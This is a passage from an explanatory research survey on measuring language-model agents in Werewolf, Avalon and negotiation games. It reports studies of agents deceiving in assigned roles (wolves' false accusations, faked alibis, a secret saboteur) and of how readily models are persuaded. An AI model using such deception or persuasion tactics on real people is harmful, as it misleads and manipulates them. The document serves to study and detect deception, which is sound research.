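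Some of the 25 definitions depend on facts that aren't in the message itself. "Lying" means stating falsehoods, and "projection" means accusing others of something the speaker has done. A judge can recognise these only by knowing the speaker's role and past actions. It would be better for a judge who doesn't know the speaker's role to label the claim or accusation, and for the program to then check it against the game record.

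### Using a tactic and persuading someone

A tactic label describes what a message attempts, which may not succeed. In one of Idziejczak and colleagues' games, an impostor called Dave began a public message with "As Dave the impostor" and a plan to sound helpful, then gave an alibi. A tagger could correctly label the alibi as a lie or an appeal to credibility, but the message got Dave voted out. Impostors exposed themselves this way, or by admitting they had faked a task, in 31 of the 640 games.

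Players who used more persuasive phrases won less often, with a correlation of −0.237. This doesn't show that persuasion causes losses, because players under suspicion have more need to defend themselves, and some games leave more time for talk. But it does mean that the number of tactics can't be used as a measure of success. Milkowski and Weninger similarly found that the number of false, evasive or incomplete statements did not predict whether the impostors won.

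Totals also depend on how much an agent talks. *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) applied the 25 tactics to a simulated election on a social network. A model judge assigned 125,254 tags to about 43,000 posts and comments, nearly three per message. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the most tags, but Bao warns that a high total mainly reflects more activity on the platform. Dividing by the number of messages would correct for activity, but it wouldn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

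Lai and colleagues ran a more direct test using human votes. They used the mix of tactics each player had used, along with the voter's starting role, to predict whether one player would vote to eliminate another. Given one pair where the first player voted for the second and one where it didn't, their model ranked the real vote higher 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With tactics alone, the figure was 54.6 per cent. Knowing how often players accused, questioned or offered evidence therefore helped very little in predicting who would vote to eliminate them, though the test used a simple model and relatively few games, and a better one might find more. What players said, and whether it was convincing, presumably mattered more.

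Linking a message to the votes that follow it is more informative. In He and colleagues' voting games, when a player called for someone to be voted out, 65 per cent of the other players' votes went to that person, compared with 24 per cent expected by chance. After GPT-5-mini's first call against a player, the figure was 74 per cent. Some of those votes would have gone to an unpopular player anyway, so measuring a tactic's effect still requires a control replay without it.

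### What wolves sound like in Chinese Werewolf

In a November 2026 study, Cui and colleagues tested how far the wording of messages can reveal deception. They analysed 5,404 public messages from 150 twelve-player games of Werewolf, played in Chinese by 12 models. Their main comparison, between ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers, leaves out players with special roles, who have different things to talk about. A Seer, for example, reports the results of nightly checks.

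A test of simple text classifiers shows why this restriction matters. One could tell wolves from villagers with 88.1 per cent accuracy, and another could tell good players with special roles from villagers with 89.8 per cent accuracy, although both of those groups were on the same side. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising the duties of a role, so high accuracy in identifying wolves does not necessarily mean that it detected lies. Messages from the same game could also appear in both the training and test data, which may have raised both figures.

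Three people scored 392 messages from 0 to 3 on six traits. Wolves scored higher on four of the traits, after adjustment for message length and which model was speaking.

| Trait | Wolves' score compared with villagers' |
|---|---|
| Excessive defensive explanation | +0.42 |
| Presenting oneself as reliable or fair | +0.32 |
| Focus on oneself | +0.26 |
| Emotional emphasis | +0.19 |
| Appeals to trust or loyalty in place of evidence | No clear difference |
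| Confident claims with little basis | No clear difference |

The raters agreed very closely, with alphas from 0.87 to 0.96, but Cui and colleagues stress that this shows only that people applied the scale consistently. Nobody checked whether the messages were true, and a wolf can describe yesterday's vote accurately while a villager sincerely makes a false accusation. The differences could arise without any false statements, since they may come from wolves' goals and private knowledge or from having to manage suspicion.

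The scores also depend on how the scale is worded. When the researchers had a model rescore 200 messages using a reworded scale, the scores changed by 0.18 points on average. Those changes are nearly as large as the wolves' difference in emotional emphasis, though some may cancel out when averaged over many messages.

Word counts were a poor substitute for human ratings. A dictionary of emotional words also gave wolves a higher score, but nearly all of the difference came from one word, *tai*, meaning "too". One wolf used it to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which judges evidence rather than expressing emotion. Removing *tai* cut the wolves' lead from 0.139 dictionary matches per 100 words to 0.002. The dictionary's scores also had a correlation of only 0.157 with the human ratings of emotion. Any study based on word counts can easily repeat the check Cui and colleagues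 used, which was to remove each word in turn.

Five model judges guessed whether single messages came from a wolf or a villager, after seeing two examples of each from the same model. They were right 60.8 to 70.2 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. So even if researchers hide the roles from a judge, a message's wording can partly reveal them.

False claims about roles are easier to verify than deception in general, because the program can compare each claim with the role list. Lan and colleagues used a similar measure in the first round of their Avalon games, sorting players by whether they revealed their identity, withheld it or assumed another. Morgana assumed another identity 10 per cent of the time and the Assassin 15 per cent. Lan and colleagues describe this as spontaneous, but Morgana's opening strategy included an instruction to pretend to be a loyal servant.

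## Asking players privately whom they trust

Labels on public messages describe only what a player was willing to say in front of its opponents, so private questions about the other players, like those used for the Sheriff's Ratio, give a better indication of what it thinks.

The program has the list of true roles, so it can score the answers. One simple score is the average rating a player gives to wolves minus the average it gives to village-side players. Suppose a Villager in a seven-player game rates the others from -3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). It gives the two wolves +1 and 0, and the four village-side players -2, -1, -1 and 0. The averages are 0.5 and -1, so the score is 1.5. A player who rates at random scores zero on average, and a player who suspects everybody equally always scores zero.

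### How accusations move beliefs

Yang and colleagues used such questions to study how models respond when one player accuses another. They had language models play 200 seven-player games of Werewolf, each with two wolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked 1,224 daytime messages in which a player voiced a suspicion or made a direct accusation. Its labels matched human readers' on 144 of 150 messages.

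The questions came only after the games were over. A model under test read the record of a game up to just before a marked message, from the viewpoint of a surviving village-side player, and rated the accuser and the target. It then received the message along with its own earlier ratings and reported how far each belief had shifted, again on a scale from -3 to +3. Yang and colleagues tested 40 configurations of 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. They tested some models both with and without a reasoning mode.

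In an invented example of what one message contributes, the model under test is reading the game as Priya, a Villager. Omar, a wolf, says, "Lena is a wolf. She keeps defending the people we ought to vote out." Lena is also a Villager.

| Player | Rating before | Reported shift | Implied rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar, the accuser (a wolf) | -2 | -1 | -3 |
| Lena, the target (a Villager) | -1 | +2 | +1 |

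Priya trusted Omar and believed him, so both of her ratings became less accurate. She now sees Lena as a probable wolf and Omar as even safer than before. If she had already rated Omar +2, a more sceptical response would have been to leave Lena's rating alone and raise Omar's, since a wolf has good reason to accuse Villagers.

The real results for the 40 configurations look much like Priya's answer. The table gives the average shift in the target's rating, where a positive number means more suspicion. An accuser counts as trusted if the model had rated it -3 or -2, and as distrusted if the rating was +2 or +3.

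| | Accuser on the village side | Accuser a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Direct accusation | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Any marked message, accuser trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Any marked message, accuser neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Any marked message, accuser distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Making a direct accusation also improved the accuser's own standing, by 0.51 points for village-side accusers and 0.34 for wolves.

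Yang and colleagues conclude that models tend to accept an accusation from a trusted player without considering that the player may be mistaken or lying. The nearly equal shifts of 0.94 and 0.96 are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model that can't see the roles should respond about equally to accusers it trusts equally. Its mistake was trusting the wolf in the first place. Stronger evidence is that the target's rating still rose slightly when the accuser was a wolf the model already distrusted.

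Larger models were better at resisting wolves they distrusted. In models with up to 4 billion parameters, suspicion of the target rose by 0.30 points and suspicion of the wolf fell by 0.56. In models with 30 billion or more, suspicion of the target fell by 0.12 and suspicion of the wolf rose by 0.47. In a preliminary test of six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, suspicion of the target fell by 0.62. Even these models followed wolves they trusted, with an average shift of 0.81.

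This resistance hurts the village when the distrust is misplaced. When the closed models distrusted an accuser who was really on the village side, the target's rating fell by 0.46. A Villager under unfair suspicion could therefore make a wolf look more innocent by accusing it.

The sizes of the shifts need some caution, because asking a model how far its belief moved just after it reads an accusation may prompt it to report some movement. Zero was still the most common answer, at 33 to 45 per cent depending on model size, so the question didn't force models to report a change. But Yang and colleagues report no control in which a neutral message precedes the same question. The shifts also don't always translate into positions on the original scale. For example, a target already at +2 that receives a shift of +2 would end up at +4, which is outside the scale.

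### Persuasive speakers and credulous listeners

All the models judged the same messages, so any difference in their judgments comes from the listener. Direct accusations by wolves raised suspicion of the target by 0.88 points among models with 5 to 9 billion parameters and lowered it by 0.13 among the six closed models. Whether a researcher finds that the wolves' accusations persuade or backfire therefore depends on which models judge them.

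A speaker's apparent skill therefore depends partly on how credulous the listeners are, so two speakers are comparable only if they address the same listeners. The listeners should also start with the same opinion of each speaker. A wolf with a good reputation moved the target's rating by 0.96, while a wolf with a bad one moved it by 0.14. Most differences in eloquence would probably produce a much smaller gap.

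If every player in a game runs on the same model and the wolves convince the village, the model may be good at persuading or easy to persuade, and the result doesn't show which. It is better to save a set of game positions and have each speaker address the same panel of listener models from each position.

Researchers should then report the results for each listener separately. Suppose one speaker shifts a small model's rating by 0.9 points and a large model's by 0.1, while another shifts them by 0.6 and 0.5. The averages, 0.50 and 0.55, are almost equal, but only the second speaker has much effect on the large model, which is the more sceptical listener.

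### WOLF's running suspicion score

In Agarwal and colleagues' WOLF games, the questions are part of play. Besides judging whether each public statement is deceptive, the listeners give its speaker a suspicion score between 0 (full trust) and 1 (certainty of deception). The program combines each listener's score with that listener's earlier suspicion of the same speaker:

new running score = 0.7 × latest suspicion + 0.3 × old running score

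Suppose a Villager starts with a running score of 0.5 for Raj and then hears three statements from him.

| Statement | Latest suspicion | Calculation | New running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj gives a plausible alibi | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.290 |
| Raj contradicts the alibi | 0.8 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.290 | 0.647 |
| Raj makes a harmless remark | 0.4 | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.647 | 0.474 |

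Agarwal and colleagues intend the older evidence to temper overreaction, but this formula gives it little weight. After the third statement, the harmless remark carries 70 per cent of the weight, the contradiction 21 per cent and the alibi about 6 per cent, so that one remark is enough to bring Raj's score back below 0.5. With the weights reversed, the three scores would be much steadier, at 0.410, 0.527 and 0.489. Researchers who publish a running score should also publish the separate ratings, so that others can recalculate it with different weights.

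Over 100 games, average suspicion of the Werewolves rose from about 52 per cent in the early rounds to 62 per cent at the end, while suspicion of the Villagers stayed near 45 per cent. But the scores poorly distinguished individual deceptive statements from honest ones. Agarwal and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.55 to 0.58. This is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive statement drew more suspicion than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5.

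When listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right 71 to 73 per cent of the time. That is only slightly better than picking statements at random, because speakers described 69.4 per cent of their own statements as deceptive.

"Right" here means that the listener agreed with the speaker's private report. A cautious Villager may call an omission deceptive, and a Werewolf may not admit to a lie. Comparing suspicion with the true roles avoids this problem. The published totals also conflict. In the summary, there are 7,320 statements and Werewolves deceived in 31 per cent of their turns. The breakdown by role covers only 324 statements, and 56 of the Werewolves' 74 (76 per cent) are classed as deceptive. Until someone reconciles these figures, WOLF is more useful as a method than as evidence about how well models detect lies.

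### Accurate trust and better results

A player can work out whom to distrust and still do badly. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this with a negotiation game in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. Five agents, each representing an organisation, negotiated the terms of a project, and one of them, the saboteur, secretly wanted the talks to fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the honest parties could pass one without the saboteur's vote. The same parties met for 20 negotiations in a row, and each agent carried over only a private trust score for each of the others, from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5.

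Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of forming these scores. One is a classical reputation formula. The agent counts each party's helpful and obstructive acts, and the program scales the counts, gives older evidence less weight and calculates

trust = (helpful + 1) / (helpful + obstructive + 2)

With totals of 3 and 1, trust is 4/6, or 0.67. In the rubric method, the agent chooses how to weight five measures, such as how often others accept a party's proposals and how often a deal failed because the party rejected it. In the free-form method, the agent chooses both the criteria and their weights. For the rubric and free-form methods, the latest judgement counts for 30 per cent of the new score and the old score for 70 per cent, the reverse of WOLF's weighting.

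An honest agent counts as detecting the saboteur if it trusts the saboteur less than each of the other three parties, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by chance. In the main setting, honest agents detected the saboteur in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments by the fifth negotiation with every method. Free-form judgement worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with about 98 per cent detection, and worst for Grok 4.1 Fast, with 75 to 89 per cent. With the rubric, detection was 74 to 77 per cent for Gemini and 96 to 97 per cent for Grok. The reputation formula came second for both models but was the most dependable, with detection never below 89 per cent.

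Although the agents' trust was accurate, giving them their scores with only a definition of trust did not significantly raise the agreement rate compared with giving them no scores. Some honest agents voted against workable deals because they expected the saboteur's rejection to block them, even though four votes were enough to pass a deal.

Agreement improved when the prompt also explained how to use trust in proposals and votes. Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. Gemini's rose by at most 16, even though its free-form scores were the most accurate. The same instructions did not produce these gains when the scores were random or all fixed at 0.5, so agents needed both informative trust scores and instructions for using them.

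To separate how good Grok's trust scores were from how well agents used them, Sarker and colleagues ran a replay in which they gave scores formed by Grok agents without the advice to agents that had it. With only one hard bargainer among the honest parties, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on how the agents had formed the scores. With two, it rose by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could have been chance. Researchers who want to know whether good private judgements help a player's side therefore have to study the player's votes as well as its ratings.

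### When a model sees its earlier answer

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that showing a model its earlier rating may anchor it, keeping the new rating too close to the old one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found a strong effect of this kind in Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. They asked Gemma to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, then asked for a final answer. Gemma changed its mind 13.1 per cent of the time when its original answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. The difference disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model.

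Relabelling the earlier answer is not a safe solution, however. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving a low score from a supposed earlier attempt. The program had picked the score at random, and the note did not identify who had given it. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw the note. The largest average drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a smaller test, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the effect.

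The remedy is to question separate copies of the listener before and after the message, so that, as with provisional votes, the second copy does not see the earlier answer. Yang and colleagues decided against this because a model that rates the players afresh may reconsider the whole game instead of reacting only to the accusation. A control replay, in which a neutral message replaces the accusation, addresses that concern. Suppose the target's average rating is -0.8 before the accusation, +0.6 after it, and -0.5 after the neutral message. The accusation then accounts for a shift of 1.1 points (from -0.5 to +0.6), not 1.4.

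### When the question changes the game

Asking a player to name a main suspect may change how it plays afterwards. The evidence from people is mixed. Rutstrom and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated versus inferred beliefs*, found that asking people for their beliefs can alter how they play a repeated game of matching pennies. Schotter and Trevino (2014), in *Belief Elicitation in the Laboratory*, reviewed the wider literature and judged that asking is not too intrusive.

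With language models, the main danger is that the answer stays in the prompt, where it can affect later choices. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) read three models' beliefs from their internal activity and then wrote those beliefs into the prompt. The models' choices changed considerably, but their results did not consistently improve.

Including beliefs about other players in agents' prompts may also affect who wins. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a rule-based program to work out whom each player in a nine-player Werewolf game should suspect. The village side won 39.0 per cent of 200 games when the agents' prompts included these suspicions, and 20.5 per cent of 200 matched games without them. The reason is unclear, because giving the suspicions only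 to the werewolves helped the village more than giving them only to the village side.

Some researchers deliberately feed the answers back to the agents. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had agents rate one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 after each round and included the ratings in the next round's planning. This makes the ratings part of the agent's design, so the results may not apply to agents that aren't asked for them.

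A researcher who only wants to measure beliefs can question a copy of the agent and then discard the copy, as the MafiaScope team did, or wait until the game is over, as Yang and colleagues did. If the questions must be asked during the live game, the researcher can run a matched set of games without them to see whether they affect votes or wins.

### When the vote ignores the belief

In Gao and colleagues' games, agents acted against the player at the top of their list of suspects about 21 per cent of the time. An agent choosing at random would pick that player 12.5 per cent of the time with eight other players alive and 25 per cent with four. But the list came from the rule-based program, so an agent that chose someone else may have disagreed with it.

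Sobotka and colleagues studied beliefs that came from the models themselves. They had three open-weight models play repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to blend in. They asked each model about hidden facts, such as who the chameleon was, and trained a simple classifier to predict the same facts from the model's internal activity. The classifier was more accurate than the model's own answers in four of five tests, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. The models also made poor use of the information they had. In about 95 per cent of the repeated two-player games, they would have earned more by choosing the best response to the beliefs the classifier found.

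Other results show a closer link between belief and action. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that models' beliefs about an opponent were related to their final moves in most of the games it covers, and that accurate beliefs improved play. In Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, agents were 9 to 40 percentage points more likely to accept an adequate offer from a party they trusted than from one they distrusted. The strength of the link varies with the model and the game, so researchers have to measure it in each study.

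The simplest way to check whether players vote according to their private ratings is to pair each rating with the vote that follows. For village-side players, the researcher counts how often they vote for the player they rated most suspicious and compares this with random voting among the players still alive. Wolves need a separate count because they know who their partners are and often have reason to vote out players they know are innocent.

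Researchers can also ask players to predict their own votes. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) describes such a test in the Trust Game, where one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the recipient decides how much to return. The model forecasts what it will do in a given role, and the researchers compare the forecast with its actual play. Just before a vote in Werewolf, a copy of the agent could name the player it expects to vote for. If the agent often votes for someone else even though nobody has spoken in between, its private ratings are a poor guide to how it will act.

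## Teamwork: measuring what a player adds to the group

An agent can sound cooperative without helping its side, so a count of trusting messages is weak evidence of teamwork. Even sincere cooperation can make a group perform worse. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of language models scored 6.3 to 41.1 per cent below their best member, even when they knew who the expert was. Members compromised between their views instead of relying on the expert, and larger teams did this more. A researcher who labelled their messages would probably have rated their teamwork as excellent. Compromising also made the teams harder to mislead, which would be useful in a game with hidden enemies.

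### When sharing helps the enemy

Lan and colleagues measured sharing, or how often agents disclose valuable information. They used ChatGPT to find disclosures in the dialogue and reported what proportion of their knowledge Merlin and Percival gave away in the first round. Both the new agents and the baseline agents shared too much. The researchers don't say how much sharing would have been right, but under the rules of Avalon a high score can mean bad play.

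Suppose Percival tries to help the good side by announcing that players 2 and 4 are Merlin and Morgana. The Loyal Servants learn that one of the two is evil. Morgana and the Assassin already know which one is Morgana, so they learn exactly who Merlin is, which is enough for them to win the game. Merlin runs a similar risk by naming both evil players, yet Percival and Merlin would each score 100 per cent for sharing.

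The opponents in the study seem to have made little use of such mistakes, since the new agents won nine of their ten games on the good side. The baseline agents lost all ten of their games. Both designs shared too much, so the sharing score can't be used to tell which played better.

It would be more useful to compare what allies and enemies learn from a message. Before and after Merlin speaks, the researcher can ask a copy of a Loyal Servant which players are evil, and ask a copy of the Assassin which player is Merlin. If the Servant's confidence in the right answer rises from 40 to 70 per cent and the Assassin's rises only from 25 to 30, Merlin has helped its side. But if the Assassin's confidence rises to 90 per cent, Merlin has probably lost the game for its side.

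In a purely cooperative task, sharing more information is nearly always better. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduces HiddenBench, 65 problems in which each agent holds some private clues and the group can find the right decision only by pooling them. Testing a model on both HiddenBench and Avalon would show whether it changes what it shares depending on who is listening or tells everyone everything.

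### Successful quests and well-chosen teams

A player's actions are better evidence of its contribution than what it says. Shi and colleagues (2023) studied seven-player Avalon and reported the share of all quests that succeeded, along with team selection accuracy, which covers only teams chosen by leaders on the good side. They also tested whether the way a leader reasoned affected how well it chose teams. In the most elaborate method, CodeAct, the leader worked out who was on the good side by writing and running a short program based on the facts of earlier rounds. All the agents ran on GPT-4, and each row of the table covers 30 games of five quests.

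| How the leader chose a team | Team selection accuracy | Quests that succeeded | Games won by the good side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 64% | 51% | 50% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 55% | 53% |
| Reasoning alternating with actions | 63% | 53% | 50% |
| Writing a program (CodeAct) | 83% | 59% | 63% |

CodeAct raised team selection accuracy by 19 percentage points but quest success by only 8. Quest success reflects the whole group's play, because it includes teams that evil leaders chose and depends on which teams the players voted to approve. Team selection accuracy depends more on individual leaders, who in these games named their teams before the discussion. But a leader in a late round still relies on what other players did and said earlier.

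The accuracy figures should also be compared with chance. Three of the seven players are evil, and the five rounds use teams of two, three, three, four and four. A Loyal Servant who includes itself and picks the rest at random has a 50 per cent chance of choosing a team that can succeed in the first round, 20 per cent in the second and third, and 50 per cent in the last two, when one evil member can't sabotage the quest alone. The average is 38 per cent. If Merlin always chose such a team and the other three good players guessed, good leaders would average about 54 per cent. GPT-4's score of 64 per cent with the standard prompt is only modestly better.

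A leader can also get credit for faulty reasoning. In one program that Shi and colleagues reproduce, the leader identifies two evil players and concludes that player 6 must therefore be good, although the game has three evil players. The program then lists five good players in a game that has four. If the team had succeeded anyway, the leader would have scored as well as one that reasoned correctly.

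Evil players in these games had to sabotage every quest they joined. In most versions of Avalon they can choose, which makes quest success a less reliable measure of the leader's judgement. Ellawela found that evil players let early quests succeed to build trust in 27 of 76 five-player games with GPT-5.1 set to low reasoning effort. With medium or high effort, they did so in 9 of 12. The second sample is small, but it suggests that good leaders will have more unearned successes against better opponents. This is another reason to count teams without evil players instead of successful quests.

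### What changes when a player is replaced

None of these measures isolates one player's contribution. A simple way to estimate it is to play matched games with and without the player and take the difference in group score. Avalon can't run with an empty seat, so in the games without the player, a standard agent has to take the same role.

This method can count the same contribution twice. Suppose the good side wins 70 per cent of games when a skilled Merlin gives hints and a skilled Percival acts on them, but 40 per cent when a standard agent replaces either or both. Subtracting 40 from 70 gives each player credit for 30 percentage points, or 60 in total, although together they add only 30.

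The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this by averaging what a player adds over all the orders in which the players could join the group. In the example, whichever skilled player joins first adds nothing and the second adds 30 points, so each gets an average of 15. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses the method to divide rewards among language-model agents. The number of games needed rises quickly with the number of players. To credit all four good players in a six-player game, a researcher would have to test 16 combinations of skilled and standard agents, each over many games.

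A more elaborate method of assigning credit isn't always more useful. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared ways of crediting agents to select past experience for them to learn from. The agents' top answer was right 40 per cent of the time with subtraction, 39 per cent with a simple average and 35 per cent with an approximate Shapley value. The authors suggest that the Shapley value spread credit too thinly and favoured routine contributions over decisive ones.

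### The same player in many groups

A player may do well with one set of teammates and badly with another. Random regrouping deals with this by placing the same player in many randomly drawn groups. The researcher first tests people or models individually and uses the results to predict each group's score. If a player's groups regularly score higher than predicted, the player is adding something that the individual tests don't measure.

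The table shows a made-up player in four groups, with scores out of 100.

| Group | Predicted score | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| 2 | 62 | 65 | +3 |
| 3 | 45 | 55 | +10 |
| 4 | 55 | 54 | −1 |
| Average | 53 | 58 | +5 |

The estimated contribution is 5 points. Another player's groups might average 62 when their members' skills predict 64. That player would have a higher raw average but an estimated contribution of −2 points.

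Four groups are too few to be confident about either player. The differences in the table vary so much that the plausible range for the first player's contribution runs from about −3 to +13. With 16 groups and the same amount of variation, the range would shrink to between 2 and 8.

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) used random regrouping to test whether people who lead groups of AI agents well also lead people well. Each of 249 human leaders led six groups of three people and six groups of three GPT-4o agents. About half began with people and the rest with agents.

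The groups solved puzzles such as diagnosing a faulty machine. Each member had some clues that the others lacked. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to gather the clues and estimate the probability of each of five answers. The score measured how close these probabilities were to the correct ones. Before leading any groups, the leaders took tests of their typing speed, reasoning and ability to solve similar puzzles alone.

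A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53 per cent of the problems, while a leader one standard deviation below average solved 10 per cent. After adjustment for leaders' individual skills, replacing an average leader with a good one still raised a group's score by about 0.55 standard deviations. The adjustment used only the leader's own test results, not the followers'. Random assignment should even out differences between followers over many groups, but with six groups per leader, some chance differences remain.

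The two tests agreed well. Leaders' scores with AI followers correlated at 0.67 with their scores with human followers, or 0.81 after correction for measurement error. Controlling for individual skills lowered these correlations to 0.52 and 0.69. The corrected figures estimate how closely the underlying abilities match, and the raw ones show how well one test of this length predicts the other.

Good leaders asked more questions than others, exchanged more turns with their followers and said "we" and "us" more often, but they did not write more words. Positive emotion was associated with better results in human groups, but this link was weaker and less certain in AI groups. A measure of leadership developed with AI followers could therefore undervalue people who lead by encouraging others.

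The study supports using AI agents as teammates when testing people. The AI version cost $23 per participant, a fifth as much as the human one. The study didn't test models as leaders, and none of the followers had a reason to lie. All the AI followers ran on the same model, so the AI half of the study doesn't show whether a leader can adapt to different kinds of agents.

To use the method in Avalon, a researcher could measure a model's individual skill by having it read saved games alone and name the evil players. The model would then play with randomly chosen teammates. The prediction for each game would have to account for the model's role, because a skilled player usually helps the group more as Merlin than as a Loyal Servant.

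### A coordinated group or ten similar players

Ten copies of a model can behave alike because they are the same model, even if they don't adjust to one another. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops statistical tests to distinguish this similarity from coordination.

The tests used a guessing game without any conversation. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many others are playing.

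Identical agents usually fail at this. If the target is 187 and everyone guesses 18, the total is 180. If everyone then moves to 19, the total is 190, and the group can swing between the two forever. To succeed, the agents have to behave differently, for example, with seven guessing 19 and three guessing 18.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that agents' guesses provide together but not separately. Suppose the next total is too high whenever exactly one of two agents guesses high, and too low when both do or neither does. If high and low guesses are equally common, one agent's guess doesn't help predict whether the next total will be too high or too low, but the two guesses together predict it perfectly.

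Such patterns can appear by chance in short games, so Riedl compared the real data with shuffled versions. One kind of shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which removes any lasting individual roles. Another disrupts the relative timing of agents' guesses. If a pattern is stronger in the real data than in nearly all the shuffled versions, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The main experiment had 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 for each of three prompts. The first prompt only explained the game and suggested a strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, job and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

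| Prompt | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | Did three agents' guesses predict the group's next error? | Lasting differences between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 37% | No better than shuffled data | Least |
| With personas | 44% | No better than shuffled data | More |
| With personas and thinking about others | 18% | Better than shuffled data | Most |

About 5 per cent of groups would have shown significant synergy by chance. Groups given the third prompt showed synergy least often, but they were the only ones whose guesses reliably predicted how far the group would miss the target next. Riedl concluded that the agents in these groups had both distinct roles and a common aim, whereas the others interacted without settling into a shared pattern.

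This coordination did not clearly improve results, as success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor overlap in the agents' information predicted success by itself, though groups with more of both did better. The third prompt also told agents to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", so the experiment shows that a prompt can produce coordination, but not that agents would coordinate without being told to.

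The test results also depend on technical choices. The main analysis sorted guesses into two levels, high and low. When Riedl used three levels and removed steady trends over time, only the groups with the third prompt lacked significant synergy. When the baseline was a set of simulated agents that each searched for the number independently, only the groups with the third prompt showed significant synergy. Researchers who use such a test should choose the baseline in advance and report results for the alternatives.

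An Avalon game has too few rounds for most of these calculations, but shuffling can still help. When both evil players join a quest, they do best to play only one failure card, because a second reveals that the team had two evil members. Suppose each plays a failure card 60 per cent of the time. If they choose independently, exactly one failure card will appear in 48 per cent of such quests. If it appears in 80 per cent, they are coordinating somehow. Pairing the Assassin's card from one quest with Morgana's from another would break up any turn-taking between them. This shuffle would not disrupt a fixed arrangement in which the Assassin always sabotages, so detecting that also requires swapping the two players' names at random.

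### Leaders nobody appointed

In Avalon, the rules decide who leads each round. To see whether agents take charge without being told to, researchers can count the instructions they give one another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using teams of Qwen3.8-27B agents on work tasks rather than games. The agents shared a forum, and nobody assigned them roles. They spent up to 12 hours on problems such as writing faster code for graphics chips or locating the source of groundwater pollution.

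Of 707 team runs, 149 contained eight or more instructions to a named teammate. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of those 149, all involving small teams working on the groundwater problem. The counts are approximate because the researchers searched the posts for characteristic words, then read samples of the matches to refine the search.

They studied one of the five runs in detail. Soon after a teammate found a promising area to search, another agent began dividing up the work, ruling out some directions and settling disagreements. This organiser wrote 31 of the 56 instructions in the five-agent team, and the program's log shows that teammates obeyed. When the organiser told one agent to wait, that agent's submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes, and they recovered to 8.3 after the wait. This obedience is evidence of leadership, but it doesn't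 prove that the organiser helped the team, which finished only fourth of ten teams of the same size. One member spent about 50 minutes mostly waiting because it obeyed.

Wang and colleagues also appointed managers in some teams of ten. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both teams without a manager and agents working independently. However, workers in managed teams could communicate only with the manager, so their lack of contact with each other may explain much of the gap.

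In Avalon, a count of the instructions each player gives should separate those given as leader from those given at other times, because the leader's job includes proposing a team. A Loyal Servant who often tells others how to vote when someone else is leading has taken on a role that the rules didn't give it. To test whether anyone followed, researchers could compare the vote after each instruction with the same vote in a control replay where the Servant stays silent.

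## How many games to run, with which roles and opponents

A difference between two agents' scores is hard to interpret without knowing how much each score would vary if the same agents played again. Lan and colleagues' new Avalon agents won nine of ten games on the good side and all ten on the evil side, while the baseline agents lost all ten of their games on the good side. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of long-run win rates that fit such a result reasonably well. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives an interval of about 60 to 98 per cent for nine wins in ten, 72 to 100 per cent for ten wins, and 0 to 28 per cent for none. If the games count as separate trials, ten were enough to show that the new design was better than the old one.

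Lan and colleagues removed one module at a time and counted wins in ten games on each side. That was too few games to show which parts of the design mattered.

| Design | Wins on the good side | Wins on the evil side |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 | 10 |
| Without analysis of other players | 6 | 6 |
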